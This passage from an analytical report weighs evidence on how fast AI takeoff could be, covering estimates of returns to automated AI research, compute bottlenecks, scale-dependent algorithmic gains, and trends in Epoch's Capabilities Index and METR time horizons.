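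An *r* below 1 therefore does not guarantee a slow takeoff. If the pace of software progress jumps eightfold at the start of the slow case, the first doubling takes about 17 days instead of 4.5 months. Each doubling still takes 23% longer than the last, but eight or nine fit into the first year. Those doublings amount to more than three years of software progress, or about a year and a half of overall progress by Davidson and Houlden's accounting, which puts this case on the border between fast and slow. The size of the jump depends on how much research can speed up when labour multiplies and compute does not, which companies could test before full automation.

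### How quickly the loop can turn

In all these equations, better software speeds up research immediately. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined what changes when the feedback takes time. He calls the length of one feedback cycle the *generation time*. If a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better training methods, the generation time is at least as long as the training run.

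The delay matters most for the continuous equation's prediction that, whenever λ is greater than β, software quality rises towards a vertical asymptote, passing every finite level by a certain date. In Chan and colleagues' case, that date comes after about 19 months. Hardly anyone believes this literally, and Ord shows that it cannot happen with a fixed generation time. Suppose that software gains an amount equal to its own square on each trip. Starting from 2, it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity halfway through the first trip.

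Ord proves that an asymptote requires software to grow without bound and generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the second condition because they add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero but have no finite total. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out an asymptote. A strong loop therefore usually produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

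Shrinking doubling times, such as those in the fast case, can mislead here. They show that growth is faster than exponential, but they can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same, simply because each trip brings a larger gain. (Ord also uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 in the same circumstances as λ/β.)

Ord's argument leaves fast takeoff possible, since compressing several years into one doesn't require an asymptote. But a delay can lengthen the timetable considerably. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose their AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model is ready, and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months. After 18 months software is about 50 times better, compared with nearly 2,000 times without the delay. Tenfold speed arrives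 after almost three years instead of 17 months.

Three months may be too pessimistic, because some improvements don't require a new model. Companies can fine-tune an existing one, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run, and any of these changes can speed up research within weeks or days. Chan and colleagues list such shortcuts but say it is unclear how much they can help. If most gains still depend on long training runs, takeoff could last several years even with an *r* well above 1.

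## Historical data on algorithmic progress and the returns to research

Since *r* largely decides whether automated research would keep accelerating, the obvious step is to estimate it from the past. On a steady path, where software efficiency and research effort each grow by a constant factor every year, the growth equation makes *r* a simple ratio:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

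Efficiency here usually means training efficiency. Growth rates are natural logarithms, so if efficiency triples each year, it grows at ln 3, or 1.10. If research effort doubles each year, it grows at 0.69, and dividing 1.10 by 0.69 gives an *r* of about 1.6, well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If effort also triples, *r* is 1.0 and automated research would only hold its pace. If effort quadruples, *r* is 0.8. An analyst with perfect data on efficiency can therefore still be wrong about whether progress would accelerate if they misjudge how fast effort grew.

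Nobody has a direct record of research effort, so every estimate uses a proxy, such as papers, authors, staff or tests. Most of the debate about *r* concerns what each proxy leaves out.

### From chess engines to language models

The best records come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports the results of a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho on Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. Stockfish's developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Erdil and his co-authors converted those gains into the extra computing time needed for the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1.

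Erdil's group also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), linear programming, and solvers for logical formulas. They counted the researchers who had published relevant work in each field, but had only one average growth rate of efficiency per field, so they could not check whether the growth equation fitted. The median estimate of *r* was above 1 in all four fields, though never significantly, and they gave more weight to chess. Even the chess figure is high compared with other research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had earlier estimated *r* at 0.32 for the whole American economy, and Erdil's group got 0.25 when they repeated that study.

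Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident in Forethought's 2025 paper on automated AI research, concluding that the empirical evidence suggested feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* recounts their objection that estimates of *r* for language models assumed efficiency gains of only threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, the log growth rate of efficiency is 2.30 a year instead of 1.10, and every such estimate of *r* roughly doubles.

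Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, applied the same Bayesian method to three fields of AI, measuring effort by the number of papers in each.

| Field | 90% interval for *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07–3.21 |

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is only slightly above 1.

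Ho and Whitfill are less confident in these numbers than the intervals suggest. Counting papers on language leaves out work that language models borrow from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that help signals pass through a deep network, which owe much to computer vision. It also leaves out the many people at AI companies who train models and publish little. The two omissions can bias the estimate in opposite directions, because the true *r* is higher than the estimate if the missing effort grew more slowly than the papers did, and lower if it grew faster.

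So Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while efficiency across the field improved threefold. They weighted the two inputs by their estimated shares of research cost, roughly two thirds for compute and one third for people. In logarithmic terms, effort then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year, and *r* comes out at about 0.95, half the 1.9 they got for language models when they used papers to measure effort.

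The formula also assumes steady growth, which may not hold for recent years. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top ECI score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. If software efficiency sped up in the same way, effort must have been growing faster than was needed to keep the pace constant, so the simple ratio understates *r*. With β at 1, a doubling of the pace over two years would raise the estimate from 0.95 to about 1.25. If reasoning models gave only a one-time boost, this correction isn't needed.

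### What remains when compute stops growing

An *r* of 0.95 or even 1.9 applies when labour and compute grow together. If research effort is a weighted product of the two and compute stays fixed, only labour's share of the return remains. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts every central estimate below 1.

The size of the cut depends on a weight that nobody has measured. Ho and Whitfill inferred their weight from spending, assuming that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to its contribution. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model by AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The table combines Ho and Whitfill's weight and Tadepalli's with three rates of efficiency growth, using OpenAI's growth in staff and compute throughout.

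| Efficiency gain per year | *r*, compute weighted 0.67 | The same with compute fixed | *r*, compute weighted 0.45 | The same with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With compute fixed, *r* exceeds 1 in only one of the six combinations, the one with the fastest efficiency growth and the lighter weight on compute. All six are within the range that informed people defend. A fixed-compute *r* slightly below 1 is also compatible with fast takeoff if automation starts with a large enough jump, so the right-hand column does not show that takeoff will be slow.

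### Turning an interval into a likelihood ratio

An interval for *r* becomes evidence about takeoff only once each hypothesis has a value of *r* attached to it. A rough calculation for computer vision needs three assumptions:

- Fast takeoff means an *r* of 1.4 and slow takeoff an *r* of 0.7, the values in the two cases worked out earlier.
- The errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, and the published interval reflects the data and hardly at all the prior.
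- An *r* based on counting papers is the *r* that governs takeoff.

On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 is centred on 1.24, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The value 1.4 lies 0.39 standard deviations above the centre, and 0.7 lies 1.78 below it. The normal curve is about 4.5 times as high at 1.4 as at 0.7, and this is the likelihood ratio in favour of fast takeoff.

The same calculation gives 1.05 for reinforcement learning, where the interval is so wide that it hardly discriminates between the hypotheses. It gives about 49 for language models, because 0.7 is far below the bottom of their interval. The product of the three results is about 230, which would raise a reader's probability from 30% to 99% based on only a few paper counts.

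The third assumption is a bigger problem than the first two, which are only crude, because it could fail for all three fields at once. Perhaps researchers get high returns when compute grows alongside them, but a shortage of compute would otherwise hold them back. Ho and Whitfill would then have found the same estimates even if takeoff were going to be slow. Suppose that, given slow takeoff, someone assigns this a 50% chance and otherwise expects an *r* of 0.7. The computer vision result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 4.5. All three results together have a ratio of just under 2, and ten more fields would not raise it above 2, because in half of the slow cases the method gives a high number in every field.

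The three estimates share other biases besides missing compute. Ho and Whitfill took the paper counts for all three from the same database, assumed constant progress in each field, and used the same growth equation. More estimates of this kind would reduce the statistical error but not these shared biases.

### Whether labour can replace compute

The weighted product used so far assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce compute at the same percentage rate however lopsided the mix becomes. In practice, substitution could be easier or harder than this. Economists measure it with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The weighted product is the case where σ is 1. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, with careful thinking taking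 the place of experiments. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually caps output, however much there is of the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for acceleration without limit when the quantity of compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the familiar condition. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements become easier to find as software gets better. Even a constant staff of human researchers would then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

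They then estimated σ from the behaviour of four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their panel has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Wages come from financial statements or, where these don't exist, from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute comes from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the estimate of σ depends on how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response.

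The first specification assumes that research depends on the raw quantity of compute. The companies increased that quantity so much that the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour and compute look like good substitutes, and a compute shortage would not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second specification counts experiments near the frontier instead. It divides a company's research compute by the compute in its training runs, because an idea that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one. Training runs grew so quickly that a frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as each operation got cheaper. Companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that experiments and researchers are complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10.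 A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

We cannot tell from the data which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it to one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that regression's near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The first estimate depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which crosses the dividing line.

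A σ below 1 can still allow fast takeoff, depending on how far below 1 it is. In an example from Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, σ is about 0.83, and unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about thirtyfold before compute prevents further acceleration. That would be ample for fast takeoff if it lasted. With labour and compute weighted equally, the maximum speed-up is about fourfold at a σ of two thirds and twofold at one half, and there is no speed-up at zero. The difference in σ between fast and slow takeoff is therefore much smaller than the gap between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Their paper barely changes the odds of either outcome, but it does show which measurement is missing.

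### Gains that appear only at large scale

The numerator of *r* also has problems. Its best-known estimate, from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), is that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tried to identify the sources of this gain by removing innovations one at a time from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed.

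The tested innovations account for surprisingly little of the estimated algorithmic progress. Most saved less than half of the compute. Their gains also overlapped, so together they improved on an older design by 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with an allowance for improvements that couldn't be tested, such as better data, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

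They found the missing factor when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, the gap is about 77-fold, and for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers at 2023 compute budgets it is 352-fold. A second change also brought larger gains at scale. In 2022, a rule known as Chinchilla replaced an earlier one by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. At 2023 budgets, the new rule improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

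The two changes and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady stream of inventions may therefore have been two inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. According to the two extrapolations, the transformer's advantage grew four- to fivefold after 2017, and this growth required no further discoveries.

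This inflates *r* as a guide to what happens after automation, because the ratio attributes all efficiency gains to research effort, including those that came from larger training runs. Those gains stop once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues add that with scale-dependent innovations, even the rate of progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. In their extrapolation, one sequence of ever larger transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer of the same size. The first comparison would give a substantial *r*, and the second would give zero.

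Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the bias runs in this direction but argues that it is small. He thinks companies usually compare a new model with last year's methods, which leaves little time for compute to grow. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the gain is 3.3 times. The fair test for an explosion is to train with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times. That is a quarter smaller on a logarithmic scale, which would lower an *r* of 1.4 to about 1.1.

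His defence works for figures that companies calculate in-house from one year to the next. But the published estimates of *r* use data spanning many years, which gives the bias much longer to build up. Adjusting *r* by a quarter also matters when the starting value is so close to 1.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is limited because they trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. Their figures for 2023 are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would produce a large error in those figures. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

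Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly tested how much data contributes to progress. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. With up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, newer data multiplied efficiency by 12.0 and newer recipes by 3.7. Together, they multiplied efficiency by about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year. This is far below the usual estimates of threefold to tenfold a year, and scale cannot inflate it because the compute budget is the same for every year. It probably understates progress at the frontier, though, where companies have private methods and use about a million times as much compute.

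Better data is ambiguous evidence about takeoff. Ho and Whitfill thought that a large role for data could lower the chance of an intelligence explosion, presumably because good data has to be collected or produced. AI developers now spend billions of dollars on data, and if that spending counts as research effort, effort has grown faster than the estimates of *r* assume. But AI systems can filter text, write new problems and build practice environments, and some of this work needs no additional chips.

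### Sixfold a year, and Kaplan's correction

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough recent estimate of yearly algorithmic progress. It places models on a single capability scale and then, as Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains, combines the trend with data on training compute to estimate how much of each improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software. Its main method gives a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, with intervals ranging from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. Two other analyses of the same data give tenfold and twentyfold.

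Given OpenAI's growth in inputs, sixfold software progress corresponds to an *r* of about 1.6 before adjusting for fixed compute. The ends of the range, twofold and fiftyfold, correspond to 0.6 and 3.4. Even if everyone agreed about effort, the uncertainty about software progress would therefore be wide enough to include both hypotheses.

All such estimates depend on how much compute went into each model, which companies seldom disclose. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes his statement that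 many used "considerably less". According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much the same on X.

Overestimates of compute imply that software improved faster than previously thought only if the overestimates grew over time. Suppose two equally capable models were released two years apart, and public figures show the later one using a thirty-sixth of the compute, which is a sixfold gain per year.

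| Error in the public figures | True saving over two years | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36-fold | 6-fold |
| Both models' compute three times too high | 36-fold | 6-fold |
| Only the later model's three times too high | 108-fold | 10.4-fold |
| Only the earlier model's three times too high | 12-fold | 3.5-fold |

The third row is the most likely, because Kaplan's correction concerns recent models and companies published more about their early ones. The statement therefore probably raises the estimate, but only indirectly, because the data behind the sixfold figure end in 2025 and cover many companies besides Anthropic. A rise from 6 to 10.4 would raise *r* from 1.6 to 2.0. The downward adjustment based on Gundlach and colleagues' work would also shrink, because smaller training runs would leave less room for scale-dependent gains.

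However, a company whose training runs stay modest while its stock of chips keeps growing must be using the remaining chips for something else, such as serving customers or running experiments. Serving customers doesn't affect *r*. If the company runs experiments, its research effort has grown faster than the size of its models suggests, so the denominator of *r* rises along with the numerator. Experiment compute at Anthropic has grown quickly, so Kaplan's statement strengthens the case for fast software progress much more than the case for fast takeoff.

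### Experiments that would measure it better

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the historical record, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They propose three kinds of experiment.

One experiment would separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms under controlled conditions, as Patel and Han have since done on a small scale. Another would assign compute budgets to researchers at random and compare how much they discover. This would measure the weight on compute, which determines which column of the table above applies. If the weight is 0.67, a team with a tenth of the usual compute budget should progress at about 21% of the usual pace, and if it is 0.45, at about 35%. If thinking can fully replace experiments, the team should slow down much less than either figure implies, at least once it has enough AI labour to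 use.

The remaining proposal is to test whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. If they do, a frontier-sized compute budget is enough for thousands of useful small experiments, and compute is a weak constraint. Reportedly, they often don't. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI quotes this remark in support of the compute bottleneck.

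Ho and Whitfill point out that testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier-sized amount of compute, which only a few companies have. A trial that randomly assigns compute budgets to teams has a subtler flaw. A team on a tight budget can still use what its well-funded colleagues discover, so it will seem to need compute less than a whole company would. Running the trial for longer increases this borrowing.

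Davidson's proposal, which is easier to carry out, is that companies publish what their newest methods achieve on last year's compute budget. A company that has just trained a large model will usually have trained smaller ones first, so it may already have most of the numbers. Several years of these figures, together with data on staff and experiment compute, would allow an estimate of *r* without the scale bias. The difference between an *r* of 1.4 and one of 0.7 would then be much harder to dismiss than it is with paper counts.

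### Likelihood ratio

Historical estimates of *r* for AI software mostly lie between about 1 and 2 before any allowance for fixed compute. This report's own estimate is that the probability of this result was 0.7 under fast takeoff and 0.5 under slow takeoff, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The probability is higher under fast takeoff because fast takeoff needs strong returns to research, so estimates well below 1 would have been evidence against it. It is no higher than 0.7 because noisy proxies for research effort could have hidden strong returns. The probability under slow takeoff is as high as 0.5 because compute grew throughout the period, so the estimates would have been much the same if compute were the bottleneck, and gains from scale would have raised them further. A reader who began with a 30% probability of fast takeoff would move to about 38%.

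## Trends in benchmarks and training compute

Estimates of *r* depend on figures for staff and compute that companies mostly keep private. Test results are public, so arguments about takeoff more often start from a chart of capabilities over time, usually Epoch AI's Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon.

### How the two scales work

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Scores have hardly changed since, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

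The ECI avoids this problem by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. They assume that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 17% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 93%. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 real scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because the models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the fit can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark. The fit does not use release dates, so any straight-line trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024)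 gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Differences of a few points mean little. Jaeho Lee had earlier put Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The order also depends on the subject, as Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it on software, 164 to 167.

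The time horizon uses human working time as its unit. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it:

1. METR wrote 228 software tasks, each with a program that judges the result.
2. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. For 29% of the tasks there were no valid timings, and METR used an expert's figure.
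3. Each AI attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures: log odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length).
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(a/b).

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a horizon of about 40 minutes, and GPT-5 had one of about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

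### The faster trend since 2024

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026 it published Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), with more tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates from this update that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

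The ECI changed pace at about the same time. The outlet Aigazine reports Epoch AI's figures as 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year since. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into time horizons. It converts 8.1 points a year into a 3.5-fold yearly increase in the horizon, and 15.3 points into an 11-fold increase. The two charts agree so closely that each adds little evidence to the other.

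The change of pace doesn't depend much on the details of METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

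Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more formally by fitting eight curves to earlier data on each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted the following six months. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Overall, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well on individual measures. The difference matters for takeoff because a single change of slope suggests a new technique, while a feedback loop would produce a curve that keeps steepening.

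### The same models on different scales

Whether progress accelerates can depend on the unit used to measure it. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model with capability C has a time horizon of about e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. The table applies this formula to four imaginary models released a year apart, each 0.55 units more capable than the last, the average yearly gain Ho and colleagues measured among leading models. The last column uses the invented benchmark from above.

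| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Gain over the previous year | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | | 17% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes | 65% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours | 94% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 24 hours | 99% |

For the same four models, capability rises steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially, and the benchmark score levels off. METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where equal multiples take up equal space, so this series appears as a straight line.

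Some tenfold gains in task length are harder to achieve than others, though. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so METR's chart probably overstates their progress in 2023 and 2024 compared with what came later. Correcting for this would, if anything, make the recent speed-up look larger.

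Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the difficulty is general. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement in AI. Benchmarks may only show which of two models is better. If so, we can rescale the scores to make progress across any series of improving models look steady, accelerating or slowing.

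Other measures disagree because they capture different abilities. One example is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Yet neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a change in trend at that time.

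The opposite happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. That 22-point gap equals nearly three years of progress at the pre-2024 pace. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning done after pretraining, and Kaplan says this step hardly changes the loss. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work on a problem, which improves benchmark results but not the loss.

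An analyst can therefore find one chart for 2026 that shows acceleration and another that shows a steady trend. The shape of a trend is good evidence only if the analyst chose the scale before seeing the data. By this standard, the 2024 speed-up is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and Epoch AI introduced the ECI that October. OpenAI's loss curve also became public only after it had bent. ECI data since late 2025 meet the standard, and they have stayed on the existing trend line.

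Still, the speed-up is unlikely to be an artefact of the scale. In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by company (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the scale were distorted at a particular score, both companies' models should have sped up on reaching that score. But Anthropic's models sped up only after they were well above GPT-4o's level.

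### What the hypotheses predicted, and what caused the change

While people do most of the research and their resources grow steadily, capabilities should rise steadily under both fast and slow takeoff, so the long straight stretches on these charts are little evidence about speed. They are better evidence for continuity, since anyone who expected AI to depart from its trend before reaching its present level has been wrong so far. They count less against Yudkowsky, who expected the break at about the point where AI understands AI research as well as people do.

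A change of slope is more informative, but only if AI's own contribution to research caused it. That contribution is very unlikely to have caused the 2024 change, because coding agents were still poor. Reasoning models are the obvious alternative explanation. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, companies used much more reinforcement learning, let models produce long chains of reasoning, and used more compute for each answer. Higher spending could also have contributed.

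The pattern of gains also suggests that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, since it works best where a computer can check the answer. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning puzzles, did not accelerate. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break. In METR's November tests, models also did worse on tasks that call for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. If AI were speeding up research in general, the gains might be broader, but AI that mainly helped with reinforcement learning would produce the same uneven pattern.

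Anthropic's later speed-up is harder to explain, because its researchers had useful coding agents by late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speed-up, we might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, since it had agents too.

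Such a rival explanation weakens the evidence even if it is uncertain. Suppose reinforcement learning had a 40% chance of producing a speed-up like Anthropic's under either hypothesis, and AI's contribution to research added 10 percentage points under fast takeoff and 5 under slow. The likelihood ratio favoring fast takeoff would then be 0.50 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.1. Ruling out reinforcement learning would raise it to 2.

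The bend in OpenAI's loss curve could also have a mundane explanation. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but treats it as the default explanation unless another fits the evidence better. Another year or two of data should help to decide, because gains from a backlog would run out, whereas a feedback loop would keep the loss falling quickly.

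*METR Time Horizons* similarly forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies will no longer be able to increase reinforcement learning compute so quickly. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without increasing the total. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total. By October 2026, growth in the ECI had not clearly slowed, but it had not sped up further either.

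### When the tasks become too easy

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, as well as tasks it usually solves, to locate the model's time horizon. Most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report, and the longest took about 30 hours. Once a model solves most of these tasks, its success rate falls to 50% at a task length for which there are few tasks or none.

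If a model solves six of ten eight-hour tasks and *b* in METR's formula is 0.6, the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 13 hours. With one more success it would cross at 21 hours, and with one fewer, at 8. Real estimates are about as sensitive to small changes. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

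METR's 95% confidence interval for that model runs from about 5 to 66 hours. At a tenfold increase per year, crossing that range takes more than 13 months, so a model a year ahead of the trend could have produced the same test results as one exactly on it. Timothy B. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate is. The chart became unreliable in 2026, when an acceleration caused by AI would have become plausible.

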